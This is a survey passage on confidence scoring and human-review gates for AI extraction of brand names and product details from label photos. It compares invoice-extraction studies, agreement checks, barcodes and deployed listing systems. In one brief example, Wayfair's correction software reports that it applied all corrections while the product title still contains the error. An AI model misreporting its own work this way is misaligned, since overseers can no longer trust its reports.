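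None of the five studies compared in detail here reports separate results for product labels, but other research works with product images more directly. *Adapting Vision-Language Models for E-commerce Understanding at Scale* (2026) includes a 1,000-example benchmark in which a model extracts details such as brand and model number using only what is visible. Adding confidence scores to a test like this would answer much of the shop's question. *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) applies a self-consistency threshold to product listing images, but uses it to choose which predictions to train a small model on. *CVE-SAI* (2026) is closer to a publishing gate, since it concerns using product attributes selectively in e-commerce search, guided by visual evidence, to control risk.

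A shop can run its own calibration study using catalogue photos for which it knows the correct text. The number of misreadings matters more than the number of photos. If the model misreads 2% of labels, 1,000 random photos will contain about 20 errors, which is enough to identify a useless score but not to choose between two good ones. Adding difficult photos provides more errors for comparing scores, but the shop still needs a random sample to set the threshold.

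## Tests of thresholds: how much can be published without review

The most direct tests of confidence thresholds come from business documents. Software extracts each field of an invoice and either approves it or sends it to a person, much as a shop publishes or reviews a brand name. But product photographs lack an invoice's fixed layout, their lettering is often stylized, and brand names have no check digits, which expose most copying errors in bank account numbers. *Region-Guided Food-Package Evidence Extraction and Abstention-Aware Draft R3337 Screening* (Nagayi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) adds that packages are curved, shiny and crowded. Tests on invoices are therefore a better guide to which confidence scores work than to how much a shop could publish without review.

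### Invoices and order forms

In the OCBC study, *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin and colleagues had Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite extract dates, totals, company names and other fields from three public collections:

| Collection | Documents tested | Types of field | Correct values (Qwen / Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocILE, real invoices | 500 | 19 | 52% / 54% |
| FATURA, synthetic invoices | 200 | 14 | 60% / 64% |
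| VRDU, advertising order forms | 200 | 9 | 63% / 64% |

The low accuracy probably comes partly from strict marking, because a company name counted as correct only if every letter and digit matched.

The models' own scores (verbalized confidence and self-consistency over five samples) had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.74. A combined score, which also used the image and the value's format and position on the page, reached 0.908 to 0.997. The next table gives the percentage of fields that could be approved using each score without errors exceeding a target. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for Qwen and the second for Gemini.

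| Collection | Score | 5% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocILE | Verbalized confidence | 0.3 / 0.1 | 1.6 / 0.1 | 12.2 / 0.6 |
| DocILE | Combined score | 20.7 / 21.4 | 39.3 / 42.6 | 58.0 / 61.1 |
| DocILE | Combined score, both models | 28.1 | 49.4 | 66.5 |
| FATURA | Verbalized confidence | 0.1 / 1.4 | 0.1 / 7.0 | 0.4 / 18.1 |
| FATURA | Combined score | 62.4 / 66.6 | 66.3 / 70.5 | 74.8 / 79.5 |
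| FATURA | Combined score, both models | 68.4 | 72.3 | 81.6 |
| VRDU | Verbalized confidence | 1.5 / 0.1 | 2.9 / 0.1 | 10.4 / 0.2 |
| VRDU | Combined score | 25.7 / 35.9 | 60.5 / 66.9 | 78.7 / 79.7 |
| VRDU | Combined score, both models | 41.3 | 70.8 | 83.8 |

Self-consistency did even worse than verbalized confidence. It never allowed more than 1.4% of fields to be published without review, even with a 20% error target. Its highest possible score is five matching answers out of five, so if too many unanimous answers are wrong, the shop can't set a stricter threshold. Jin and colleagues attribute the poor result to systematic errors. On one order form, Gemini gave the time stamp in the footer as the issue date, with a verbalized confidence of 0.995. The footer was legible, so the model would probably have given the same date each time it was asked.

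The coverage figures depend heavily on how accurate the models were to begin with. If a share $a$ of all readings is correct and the error target is $\alpha$, at least $1-\alpha$ of the published readings must be correct, and so

$$\text{coverage} \le \frac{a}{1-\alpha}$$

Qwen got 60.2% of the FATURA fields right, which limits coverage to 66.9% at a 10% error target. The combined score approved 66.3%, almost the maximum. On DocILE, the limit for Qwen was 57.4% and the score approved 39.3%. A shop whose model reads 95% of labels correctly could meet a 10% target by publishing everything. It would be more useful for that shop to know how much it could publish at a 1% or 0.5% target, but the lowest target tested was 5%.

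A 10% error rate would be far too high for public listings. By the earlier calculation for three independent fields, 27% of listings would contain at least one error. Jin and colleagues describe a single wrongly approved amount or account number as a critical error, which is hard to reconcile with any of the three targets. Stricter targets can also greatly reduce coverage. On the order forms, lowering the target error rate from 10% to 5% cut coverage from 70.8% to 41.3%, even with both models.

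### Image, position and format checks

The combined score starts with 34 measurements of each extracted value. A set of small decision trees, trained on fields with known answers, turns them into one probability. Jin and colleagues sort the measurements into three groups.

Perception covers whether the text was legible. The software crops the part of the page that contains the value and measures its sharpness, contrast and letter height. It also compares the model's reading with an OCR engine's reading of the same spot and counts easily confused characters, such as 0 and O.

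Layout covers whether the value is where that kind of field usually appears. The software finds the nearest word that could be a label, preferably to the left of the value on the same line, and measures the offset in units of the label's height:

$$z = \frac{\text{centre of value} - \text{centre of label}}{\text{height of label}}$$

If the words "Invoice date" are 10 pixels high and the date is 80 pixels to their right, the horizontal offset is 80 divided by 10, or 8, and it stays the same if the scan is resized. The software then retrieves up to 50 earlier documents whose text occupies the same parts of the page and compares the offset with theirs. If it finds none, it uses the usual position across the whole collection.

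Validation checks whether the value makes sense. A date must be real, net plus tax must equal the total, and certain account numbers must pass their check-digit test. Validation also includes checking whether a second model extracted the same value.

For a product label, the three groups hold up very differently:

| Check | On a product label |
|---|---|
| Sharpness, contrast and letter height | Works, and can prompt a request for a new photo |
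| Agreement with an OCR engine | Works on plain type, with more false alarms on stylized logos |
| Easily confused characters | Works for sizes and model numbers, less so for brand names |
| Usual position of the field | Mostly lost, except on nutrition panels and similar tables |
| Valid format and range | Works for sizes and weights, but almost any string can be a brand |
| Arithmetic | Works on some packs: six bottles of 330 ml must make 1.98 litres |
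| Check digits | Works only for the barcode |
| Agreement with a second model | Works unless both models make the same mistake |

The loss of the layout checks matters most. They accounted for 49% of the combined score's behaviour, perception for 39% and validation for 12%. The strongest single measurement was the number of similar earlier documents. Because the checks overlap, the score might lose much less than half its usefulness without the layout checks, but this evidence doesn't justify expecting an AUROC above 0.9 on bottles.

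In one of the four errors that Jin and colleagues illustrate, Qwen added a radio station's call sign to the correct vendor name. The other three involve correctly read text in the wrong field, as when Qwen returned the name of the employee who requested a purchase instead of the vendor. A similar error with a product image would be putting the distributor's name in the brand field. The text's position is an excellent guide to this kind of mistake, but it doesn't help detect a missing letter, such as when glare hides the F in SHIFT on a label.

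Jin and colleagues consider their limitations mild for a bank. New document templates are rare there, and the bank has years of approved documents to learn from. A marketplace gets new package designs every day, and its old listings may contain uncorrected errors. The arithmetic and check-digit rules added little in their tests, partly because these documents contained no account numbers to check.

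### Two prompts for one model

*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) describes ExtractConf, which has GPT-4o read each document twice with different prompts. The first prompt asks for each field's value, which pushes the model to supply one even if the field is missing. The second asks the model to list the values it finds on the page, which makes it more likely to miss small print. If only the first prompt produces a value, the model may have invented it.

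A simple version of this comparison is to ask the model for the brand and then for all visible text, as suggested earlier for the Select Choice box.

ExtractConf combines the comparison with token probabilities, OCR confidence, image sharpness and the position of the text, for 40 measurements in all. Kumar trained it on 1,072 invoice fields from DocILE and tested it on another 267, of which GPT-4o had extracted 73.4% correctly:

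| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.692 |
| Average token probability | 0.705 |
| Self-consistency, five samples | 0.744 |
| Agreement between the two prompts only | 0.828 |
| Trained on token probabilities only | 0.880 |
| Trained on OCR measurements only | 0.896 |
| All measurements except those from the second prompt | 0.911 |
| All measurements | 0.928 |

The increase from 0.705 to 0.880 is encouraging for a shop that can get token probabilities. The score that reached 0.705 uses only the average token probability, while the one that reached 0.880 also uses the lowest probability and how widely probability was spread over the alternatives at each token. The second prompt added 0.017, a small gain on a test with only 71 wrong fields.

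Kumar's headline result is 99.1% accuracy among the most confident 80% of fields, which can't be right for these 267 fields. About 196 of them were correct and 80% of the set is 214 fields, so even a confidence score that ranked every correct field first would reach only 196/214, or 91.6%. If the 99.1% comes from this test set, it must be one error in a group of 106 to 117 fields, because two errors would require more correct fields than the set contains. The confident group would then be 40% to 44% of the fields, which is still a good result. With one error in about 110 fields, the true error rate could be as high as roughly 4%.

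Kumar also applied the trained score to 828 fields from shop receipts, without retraining it. GPT-4o had read 88.6% of these correctly. The AUROC was 0.858, and recalibrating the scores on receipts improved their calibration but not their ranking. Kumar reports precision and a related measure, F1, at a threshold of 0.5, and from these one can work out how much the gate would have approved:

| Version of the score | AUROC | ECE | Coverage at 0.5 | Errors among approved fields |
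|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.237 | 81% | 4.6% |
| Recalibrated with isotonic regression | 0.839 | 0.029 | 95% | 9.1% |
| Recalibrated with logistic regression | 0.854 | 0.025 | 97% | 10.1% |

Recalibrating the scores made the gate much weaker. The original scores were too low, and once they were corrected, nearly everything passed the same threshold, with an error rate close to the 11.4% found with no gate. A shop that recalibrates its scores but keeps the old threshold could double its error rate.

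### The same threshold on unfamiliar forms

In *VERDICT*, Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026) tested a system for checking extracted values on both familiar and unfamiliar documents. Gemini 3 Flash extracted the values, and a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, marked where on the page each one came from. A classifier then estimated whether each value was correct, using Qwen's hidden states, like the probes described earlier, and an OCR check. They trained the system on invoices and assorted business documents, then tested it on more of the same and on two new kinds of form, shareholder notices and registrations of foreign agents.

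| Threshold | Familiar documents | Shareholder notices | Foreign-agent forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% errors | 22.8% errors | 13.6% errors |
| 0.50 | 11.6% errors, 62% coverage | 18.3% errors, 74% coverage | 4.6% errors, 49% coverage |
| 0.70 | 8.8% errors, 56% coverage | 16.8% errors, 55% coverage | 3.5% errors, 30% coverage |
| 0.80 | 7.3% errors, 52% coverage | 16.5% errors, 45% coverage | 3.0% errors, 23% coverage |
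| 0.90 | 5.5% errors, 45% coverage | 18.1% errors, 34% coverage | 2.3% errors, 16% coverage |

The threshold works as intended on familiar documents. It barely helps on the shareholder notices, where fields with a confidence above 0.90 were wrong 18% of the time, compared with 23% for all fields. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 sent more fields to review and slightly raised the error rate among those approved. On the foreign-agent forms, the confidence scores were too low. A threshold of 0.50 kept errors under 5%, while a threshold of 0.90 would have sent 84% of the fields to review.

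A shop could see both problems in one catalogue. For example, a threshold that works for canned food might be useless for perfume and needlessly strict for books.

It is less clear how many labelled examples a shop needs from each category. Harikrishnan and colleagues recommend labelling about 120 fields from the new source and continuing to train the classifier on them. On the shareholder notices, this raised the AUROC for whether the model had marked the right place on the page from 0.641 to 0.905. The results were mixed for whether the value itself was correct, which is what a shop cares about. That AUROC rose from 0.605 to 0.799 on the notices but fell from 0.841 to 0.745 on the foreign-agent forms, where it reached only 0.769 even with 358 labelled fields. This is probably because Gemini read those forms well, so 124 labelled fields contained only about 17 errors to learn from. A shop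 with an accurate model would have the same difficulty, and might do better to keep the score as it is and use its labelled examples to reset the threshold.

In another test, the researchers removed the small model and searched the OCR text for each value. With a threshold of 0.90 on familiar documents, this approved 13% of fields, compared with 45% for the full system. On the shareholder notices, with a threshold of 0.50, the OCR search did better, approving 87% of fields with 15.4% errors, while the full system approved 74% with 18.3% errors. The notices suit a text search because they are printed forms on which the values appear exactly as written. An OCR check also costs much less to run and seems to work better than the full system when the documents change.

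The confidence score was worse at separating right values from wrong ones when a form had several fields of the same type, such as three dates. Packages have many such groups. A food label may list a net weight, a drained weight and a serving size, all in grams, so a shop has reason to watch those fields more closely.

### A working invoice system

*MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes a system that a company uses for real invoices. The system sends a person any document that fails a consistency check or scores below a threshold, usually set between 80% and 90% depending on the supplier and the field. The paper doesn't compare thresholds, so it provides no evidence that this range works.

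The paper's most prominent figure, 97% automation, is the share of documents that stayed in the AI system (926 of 955), but people still reviewed about 15% of those. The other 29 went to older software or a manual web form. In a sample of 100 documents, the system got every required field right in 92.5% of them without human help and 98.5% with it. If 15 of those 100 went to review and the reviewers fixed every error they saw, the other 85 would contain about 1.5 faulty documents, a selective risk of 1.8%. This rough estimate from a small sample is closer to what a shop would want than the 5% to 20% targets in the OCBC study.

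The invoice system also raises its confidence in a field to near certainty when the numbers add up. This is reasonable for the subtotal, tax and total, because they are unlikely to match by accident, but it should not extend to the company name beside them. Similarly, correct arithmetic on a multipack supports the bottle size and count, but the brand still needs its own check.

### Food packages

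Nagayi and colleagues tested a gate on real product photographs. Their software checks whether South African food packages would need warning symbols under draft rules on sugar, saturated fat, sodium and sweeteners. It finds the nutrition panel, the ingredient list and the product name, reads them with an OCR engine, and applies the rules. If evidence is missing, uncertain or contradictory, it makes no decision. Qwen3-VL 8B then reads the relevant part of the photo, and the software applies the rules again.

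Nagayi and colleagues checked 65 products by hand and could settle the right answer for 60:

| | OCR and rules only | With the vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Decided automatically | 31 of 60 (51.7%) | 39 of 60 (65.0%) |
| Correct among those | 30 of 31 (96.8%) | 38 of 39 (97.4%) |
| Decided automatically, all 442 products | 18.8% | 40.0% |

The last row is the better measure of coverage. The researchers deliberately included many products that the software had already decided, so the 60 products overstate how often it reaches a decision. The accuracy is also uncertain because the vision-language model decided only eight of the hand-checked products. All eight decisions were right, but that is consistent with a true error rate as high as 31%. Across all 442 products, the vision-language model made more than half of the automatic decisions.

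Some correct decisions also rested on wrong readings. For a packet of split peas, the model read the sugar content as 0.7 g per 100 g when the label listed 2.7 g. Both are far below the 10 g limit, so the decision was right, but a shop that published the figure would have published an error. Of the model's 61 usable nutrition readings, 47 (77%) were correct. It got 18 of 20 sodium values right but only 14 of 21 sugar values. It did better on simpler questions, such as whether the product was solid or liquid, where 19 of 20 answers were right.

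This gate uses rules about what evidence must be present instead of a confidence threshold, so the researchers didn't test calibration. The approach still seems useful for a shop, because a rule such as "publish the size only if the photo shows a number with a unit and the OCR engine found it too" needs no probability from the model. The researchers also tried a second model, Phi-3.5-Vision, but dropped it because it confidently matched nutrients with values from the wrong rows.

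*AutoPKG* (2026), which describes a system that collects product attributes from marketplace listings, compared eight vision-language models with human labels. Without a confidence threshold, between 39% and 69% of the values they extracted were correct. The most accurate model, Gemma 3 27B, found only 42% of the values it should have. The task was harder than copying a brand name because the sellers' descriptions were often incomplete or ambiguous and many photos didn't show the attribute. At 69% accuracy, even a confidence score that perfectly separated correct values from wrong ones would allow at most 72% of values to be published at a 5% error target.

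### When two models agree

Checking whether models agree looks like the simplest improvement a shop could make, since it requires no training and works with any vendor. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus Entropy*, reason that correct readings of a text should match because there is only one right answer, while errors should differ because a text can be misread in many ways. They compared the outputs of 210 models on a text-reading benchmark with those of a reference model. For most models, accuracy rose as they required closer agreement to keep an answer.

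They also compared agreement with a common alternative, in which a second model sees the image and the reading and grades the reading. They used each method to sort 1,000 PDF pages, which people had scored for accuracy, into four quality bands. Agreement had F1 scores of 48 to 51 out of 100, and grading had 36 to 40. Agreement was better at finding the worst pages, scoring 65 to 70 compared with 48 to 55. For the best pages, grading did better with two of the three models used as the second reader.

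A test by Harikrishnan and colleagues also suggests that grading is weak. They asked Qwen3-VL-4B whether each value Gemini had extracted was correct. Its answers were right 69.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for always answering "yes". If a shop pays for a second model, it should probably have that model read the label without seeing the first reading.

In the OCBC results, using both models barely changed the AUROC, and on the order forms it was slightly lower than for Gemini alone, at 0.928 compared with 0.934. But coverage at the 10% target rose to 70.8%, from 60.5% for Qwen and 66.9% for Gemini. The second model helped because the software kept the value with the higher combined score when the models disagreed, so more values were correct. A shop could get the same benefit if one model reads SHIFT, the other reads SHIT, and an OCR engine or a brand list supports SHIFT.

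Two models can make the same mistake, and two invented cases show how much this matters. In both, each model misreads 5% of labels, and the shop publishes a reading only if the models agree. In the first case, the models' errors are independent, and when both are wrong they give the same wrong text half the time. In the second, 2% of labels have a defect that makes both models return the same wrong text, and the remaining errors follow the same pattern as in the first case.

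| | Coverage | Errors among published readings |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 90.4% | 0.14% |
| Some shared errors | 94.1% | 2.2% |

Shared errors raise the risk about sixteenfold. They also raise coverage, so a shop that tracked only how often the models agreed would think the case with shared errors was better.

Real models sometimes share errors. In the photographs by blind people described earlier, three of the four models called a partly visible can of Sprite Zero a Pepsi, so a majority vote would have led to publishing the wrong name. In the blurring experiments, three models confidently gave wrong answers to some of the same questions. Models trained on similar text are likely to be biased toward the same common words and famous brands. If glare hides the F in SHIFT, every model also receives the same incomplete image. Zhang and colleagues are probably right that most errors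 differ, but a shop needs to know how many are shared. Jin and colleagues don't report how often their two models agreed on a wrong value.

A shop can estimate the error rate among labels on which its models agree by having people check a random sample of them. If they find no errors in 300 labels, the rate is probably below 1%. The check should also include difficult groups, such as names one letter away from a common word, because the models are more likely to make the same mistake on them.

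An OCR engine is a more independent check than another vision-language model because it has almost no language prior. If a label is printed FRESSH, the engine has a good chance of returning FRESSH while two language-based models return FRESH. It can't recover a letter that the photo doesn't show, so it offers little protection against misreadings caused by a missing letter, such as SHIT.

### Brand registers and barcodes

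To catch an error that comes from the photo itself, a shop needs information from outside the photo, such as a register of brand names. In the earlier example of ten readings, a threshold of 0.85 published two errors, MARLOW for MARLOWE and SHIT for SHIFT. A register that contains the real names and neither misreading would stop both. The gate would then publish NORDAL, VELTA and PINE & CO, plus the size "500 ml", which needs a format check instead of a register check.

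A register could also increase coverage. KOBRI, TARNWELL and ZUUM were correct readings with scores below the threshold, and a shop might publish them because they match registered names. But a misreading can also match a real brand. BRYCE, the misreading of BRYNE, would pass if the shop sells another brand called BRYCE, and so would "Quaker" on a box from Select Choice. A match is therefore stronger evidence for an unusual name than for one that differs from another brand by a single letter.

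New brands cause the opposite problem. Suppose a shop has 10,000 readings and 3% are wrong. The register lacks 80% of the wrong readings, and it also lacks 10% of the correct ones because the brands are new:

| | Correct readings | Wrong readings |
|---|---|---|
| In the register, published | 8,730 | 60 |
| Not in the register, reviewed | 970 | 240 |

The shop publishes 87.9% of the readings, and 0.7% of those are wrong. Most of the readings in the review queue are correct names of new brands. Once a reviewer confirms a name, it can go into the register, so the queue should shrink over time.

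A barcode is more specific because it identifies one product. It also has the check digit that a brand name lacks. In the common 13-digit format, the last digit $c$ follows from the other twelve:

$$c = \bigl(10 - (d_1 + 3d_2 + d_3 + 3d_4 + \dots + d_{11} + 3d_{12}) \bmod 10\bigr) \bmod 10$$

For the invented number 200123456789, the sum in the inner brackets is 97, so the check digit is 3. Misreading any single digit changes the result, so the software can reject the number. If the number is valid and the product record lists the brand as SHIFT, the shop knows to correct "SHIT", no matter how confident the model was or how many other models agreed.

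The checks differ in which misreadings they are likely to catch:

| Misreading | Repeated samples | Second model | OCR engine | Brand register | Barcode record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRESSH read as FRESH | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Only if FRESH isn't a brand | Yes |
| SHIFT read as SHIT because of glare | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes | Yes |
| Select Choice read as Quaker | Possible | Possible | Likely | No | Yes |
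| Distributor's name given as the brand | Unlikely | Possible | No | Only if the distributor isn't a brand | Yes |

These ratings follow from how each check works, and a shop would have to confirm them on its own photos. The barcode column assumes the barcode is visible and the record correct. The barcode is usually on the back or base of a package, but sellers often photograph only the front, so the shop may have to ask for a second picture. Handmade and second-hand goods may have no barcode at all. The names in the record and on the label can also differ harmlessly, as when the record contains a company's full legal name and the label shows only the brand.

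The source of a record matters as much as whether the reading matches it. If a shop builds its product database from readings that nobody reviewed, the first misread SHIFT bottle creates a record with the brand SHIT. When the model makes the same mistake on the next seller's bottle, which has the same barcode, the wrong reading matches the wrong record. The shop can avoid this by comparing readings only with records that come from the brand owner or that a person has checked.

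## Deployed listing systems and reported failures

Companies rarely publish the error rates of their listing systems, but several have described how they decide what to publish. They differ mainly in who checks uncertain text. The supplier usually checks it at Wayfair, the seller at eBay, and a paid reviewer at DoorDash and Instacart.

### Wayfair

Wayfair, an online furniture retailer, receives product details from its suppliers and uses AI models to find mistakes in them. OpenAI (2026), which supplies some of the models, describes the process in a customer story. The models compare each product's details with a guide that defines every label. If confidence is high, the system changes the listing and notifies the supplier, but low-confidence or high-risk changes take effect only after the supplier confirms them. Wayfair's staff also inspect samples of the output.

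The rule for high-risk changes resembles the earlier proposal to send every offensive word to a person regardless of its score, though OpenAI doesn't say which changes Wayfair considers high-risk. Notifying the supplier afterwards is fine for ordinary errors, such as wrongly changing a table's wood from walnut to pine, because the supplier can fix them the next day. But an offensive brand name could cause harm before the supplier opens the message.

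OpenAI illustrates the system with a "Round Walnut Solid Wood Coffee Table". The software changes the listed wood to pine and reports that it has applied all corrections automatically, but the product's name still contains "Walnut". As with the SHIFT bottle, correcting one field can leave the same error in the title.

The published figures for Wayfair's system measure activity more than accuracy. According to PYMNTS's *Wayfair Uses AI to Catch and Correct Bad Product Listings* (2026), OpenAI originally wrote in March 2026 that Wayfair had corrected 2.5 million product tags. In the September version of the post, OpenAI writes that Wayfair has validated more than 11 million product specifications. It later uses the same figure for products, and elsewhere puts the number of processed products at more than 1 million. It is therefore unclear how much of the catalogue the system has checked. In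 a controlled test, the system increased clicks and improved search ranking, but these gains do not establish that its tags are accurate, because a wrong tag can also attract clicks.

### How often Wayfair's corrections are right

Wayfair's *How We Used AI as a Lab Assistant to Run 110 Experiments* is more informative about accuracy. For each tag, a model looks at the product's images and description, then keeps the current value, suggests a new one or marks the tag as unsure. In December 2025, five scientists tested 110 versions of this system in three days, mainly to make it cheaper. A pilot with a million products would have cost about $400,000 with the existing version, or 40 cents per product. That is close to the 50 cents assumed for a human review in the earlier examples, although each product has many tags. The winning version cut the cost by 94%, to about 2.4 cents per product, largely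 by checking several tags in one request.

| | Existing version | Winning version |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 79% | 80% |
| Recall | 67% | 60% |
| Suggested value correct | 37% | 46% |

Precision is the share of flagged tags that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong tags that the model flagged. The cheaper version missed 40% of the wrong tags, compared with 33% before.

The last row matters most for automatic publishing. Suppose the winning version flags 100 tags and the shop applies every suggestion. The result depends on whether the 46% refers to all flagged tags or only to those that really were wrong:

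| Effect of the change | 46% of all flagged tags | 46% of the wrong tags |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value becomes right | 46 | 37 |
| Wrong value becomes a different wrong value | 34 | 43 |
| Right value becomes wrong | 20 | 20 |

In both cases the catalogue improves, because the model fixes more tags than it breaks. But more than half of the new values are wrong, which helps explain why Wayfair doesn't publish them all. The changes the model makes with high confidence are presumably more accurate, but neither Wayfair nor OpenAI reports an error rate for them, so outsiders can't tell how well the confidence threshold works.

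### Checking dimensions

Wayfair's system for checking dimensions is closer to reading a label, because many furniture images have measurements printed on them. Wayfair's *How We Validate Product Dimensions at Scale With Multimodal GenAI* describes these steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracts a measurement from the text and another from the images, with a confidence score for each.
2. It suggests a final value only if the two sources don't conflict.
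3. The system compares this value with the supplier's.
4. It drops the case if confidence is low or the difference is small.
5. It asks the supplier to review the remaining conflicts.

Wayfair developed the system on about 5,000 human-labelled records and had staff check its results on new products. It then ran a pilot on more than 100,000 products, in which suppliers reviewed the flagged cases. The system had a precision of over 85% and a recall of over 70%, compared with less than 50% and 7% for earlier machine-learning methods. Wayfair still wants higher precision before it corrects dimensions without asking the supplier.

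Here, unlike in the gate for the SHIFT bottle, a low score leaves the supplier's figure online without review. That is reasonable when the supplier is usually right, but a shop that creates a listing from a photograph has no earlier value to keep. The tolerance for small differences is also unsuitable for brand names, where one letter matters.

### DoorDash and Instacart

*Using LLM to transcribe restaurant menu photos* (Mai, Hu and Yang, 2025) describes how DoorDash, a food delivery company, reads restaurant menus from photographs. This system is the closest deployed equivalent to a gate for product labels. The first version used an OCR engine to extract the text and a language model to sort it into dishes and their details. It made mistakes mainly on menus that were inconsistently structured or only partly visible, and on photos that were dark or had glare.

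DoorDash trained a separate "guardrail" model to predict whether each menu transcription was accurate enough, instead of relying on the language model's self-reported confidence. The guardrail model uses the photo, the OCR output and the language model's result. If a transcription passes, DoorDash uses it. Otherwise, a person transcribes the menu.

The simplest of the five guardrail designs, LightGBM, worked best. It combines many small decision trees, much like the combined score in the OCBC study. A design built on a vision transformer, a more complex image model, performed worst. Mai and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of labelled examples, which most shops would also face.

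DoorDash later added models that read the photo directly. They handled context better than the OCR system but failed more often on poor photos. No model was clearly the best, and the guardrail let DoorDash use several and keep the transcriptions that passed. A shop could copy this, but a guardrail trained on one model's mistakes may not detect another's.

The guardrail evaluates each menu as a whole, so a transcription can pass with a few errors. If the standard were 98% of dishes correct, a 100-dish menu could pass with two wrong names. A shop needs a separate score for each field, or at least for the brand.

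Lin's *Scaling Catalog Attribute Extraction with Multi-modal LLMs* describes how Instacart, a grocery delivery company, scores each field that its PARSE system extracts, such as flavour or the number of sheets in a box of tissues. The system prompts the model a second time to judge whether the extracted value is correct, and the model must begin its reply with "yes" or "no". The probability of "yes" becomes the confidence score. Human auditors review and correct low-scoring values. People or another model also evaluate periodic samples of the results for new products, which can reveal errors that received high scores.

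A model that used packaging images as well as text had 10% higher recall for the number of sheets than one that used text alone. It could also work out the total of 372 when the description said "3 boxes of 124 tissues".

The second prompt resembles the yes-or-no grading that did poorly in the tests of VERDICT. A probability is more useful than a yes or no because it allows a stricter threshold. If glare hides the F on the bottle, the check will help mainly when the seller's description mentions SHIFT, because the second prompt can include that text. Walmart uses a separate checking model trained on human-validated data, which could reduce shared mistakes.

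### eBay

At eBay, the seller is the safeguard, reviewing the form that OPAL has filled in. eBay's Zhang and colleagues tested OPAL on 100,000 items whose details people had checked. They trained three versions, each starting from a different open model, and the best one improved on all three measures:

| Measure | Trained on ordinary listings | Full OPAL training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the correct title and details | 0.42 | 0.63 |
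| Matching details, such as brand or colour (F1) | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Field names that eBay's form accepts | 0.71 | 0.82 |

An F1 of 0.52 means that if a listing has ten correct details and the model fills in ten, about five match. The true quality is probably better than the score suggests, because an item can have several acceptable titles and descriptions. The score also combines details printed on the package with ones the model has to infer, so it doesn't show how often OPAL misreads a brand name. In one example, OPAL read the certification number from a small label on a trading card. In another, a version still in training mistook a sloth-shaped golf club cover for a stuffed toy.

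Zhang and colleagues also compared OPAL with an older eBay system that searched for similar products. OPAL raised the rate of completed listings by 53% in simulated sessions and won 60% of direct comparisons. InternVL2.5-78B judged those comparisons and had also prepared OPAL's training data, so it may have favoured OPAL's style. The higher completion rate isn't evidence of accuracy, since a seller who overlooks a wrong brand name also completes the listing.

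eBay sellers can now use a feature called Magical Listing, which identifies an item from a photo and fills in the form. OPAL may or may not be the model behind it. In September 2026, eBay's chief executive, Jamie Iannone, credited it with 50% more listings per seller in the United States. Morton (2026), in *eBay Calls AI Magical Listing A Success Amid Growing Seller Complaints*, reports a less happy view from sellers. Some objected that the app forced them to start with a photo for the AI. One said that correcting its mistakes took about three times as long as the old process.

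In a test earlier in the year, Magical Listing identified a mousepad with a sea turtle on it as a ceramic plaque, so the title and other details were also wrong. Because such errors are linked, one mistaken identification can produce several wrong values with high confidence scores if each field is scored separately.

In the other case, the AI put an item of girls' clothing into baby and toddler sizes. The seller noticed but couldn't select the right size. Her family got around this by photographing nothing, so the AI had nothing to identify. Seller review protects a listing only if the seller notices the mistake and the form lets them correct it.

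eBay's figure and the complaints can both be true, because a feature can increase the number of listings while annoying some sellers and adding errors. The 50% figure doesn't measure accuracy, and the complaints come from people unhappy enough to post, so neither shows what share of listings contain a mistake.

### Advice from document-reading services

*Best Practices*, in AWS's documentation for its text-reading software Amazon Textract, defines the confidence score as the probability that a prediction is correct. It suggests that a threshold as low as 50% might be enough for archiving material such as handwritten notes, while financial decisions might require 90% or more.

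Under the cost rule, if the scores are accurate, a threshold of 50% makes sense when an error costs twice as much as a review, and 90% when it costs ten times as much. If a review costs 50 cents, those errors would cost $1 and $5. Many wrong financial decisions cost far more than $5, so the "or more" in the advice matters.

Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores* gives a similar definition for its Document Intelligence service, where a prediction with a score of 0.95 is likely to be correct 19 times out of 20. Microsoft suggests using the score to accept a value or flag it for review but doesn't recommend a specific threshold. Its recommendation of at least 80%, and close to 100% for financial or medical records, applies to the estimated accuracy of a customer's trained model, not the confidence in a single field.

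Microsoft also distinguishes between finding a field and reading it. A field's score can reflect confidence in the value's position, while each word has a separate score for its transcription. On the SHIFT bottle, the brand name could get a high field score and a much lower word score. Microsoft therefore advises customers to consider both, although its newer custom models already include the word scores in the field score.

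LandingAI, which sells a similar service, tells customers that a higher score means the model was more certain, but warns that the score "is not a probability of correctness". A score of 0.90 can therefore mean different things on two services, even if both use a scale from 0 to 1. A shop can't assume that a threshold from one service will suit another, and it has even less reason to apply AWS's 90% to a VLM's token probabilities.

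Google's Document AI lets customers test the scores on their own documents. Google Cloud's *Evaluate performance* says a test gives results for all fields together and for each field separately, which would help a shop that cares most about the brand. A copy of Google's software definitions at Rust Digger also lists the expected calibration error, with a version that counts only exact matches. Brand names need the exact version, because a more lenient test might accept MARLOW for MARLOWE. The shop would still need to measure discrimination separately.

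### How well word filters work

Offensive words are a job for a separate filter, which can also fail. Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, tested filters on pictures from five AI image generators. They asked each generator for scenes with an offensive word in them, such as a panda holding a sign. One filter read the text with an OCR engine and passed it to Detoxify, a program that scores how offensive a text is. The other two were image filters designed to catch nudity and violence. The table shows the share of pictures that each filter caught:

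| Image generator | OCR and Detoxify | Stable Diffusion's image filter | Multiheaded Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 91% | 46% | 16% |
| SD3 | 76% | 33% | 14% |
| Infinity | 65% | 31% | 10% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 61% | 34% | 6% |
| SDXL | 50% | 27% | 7% |

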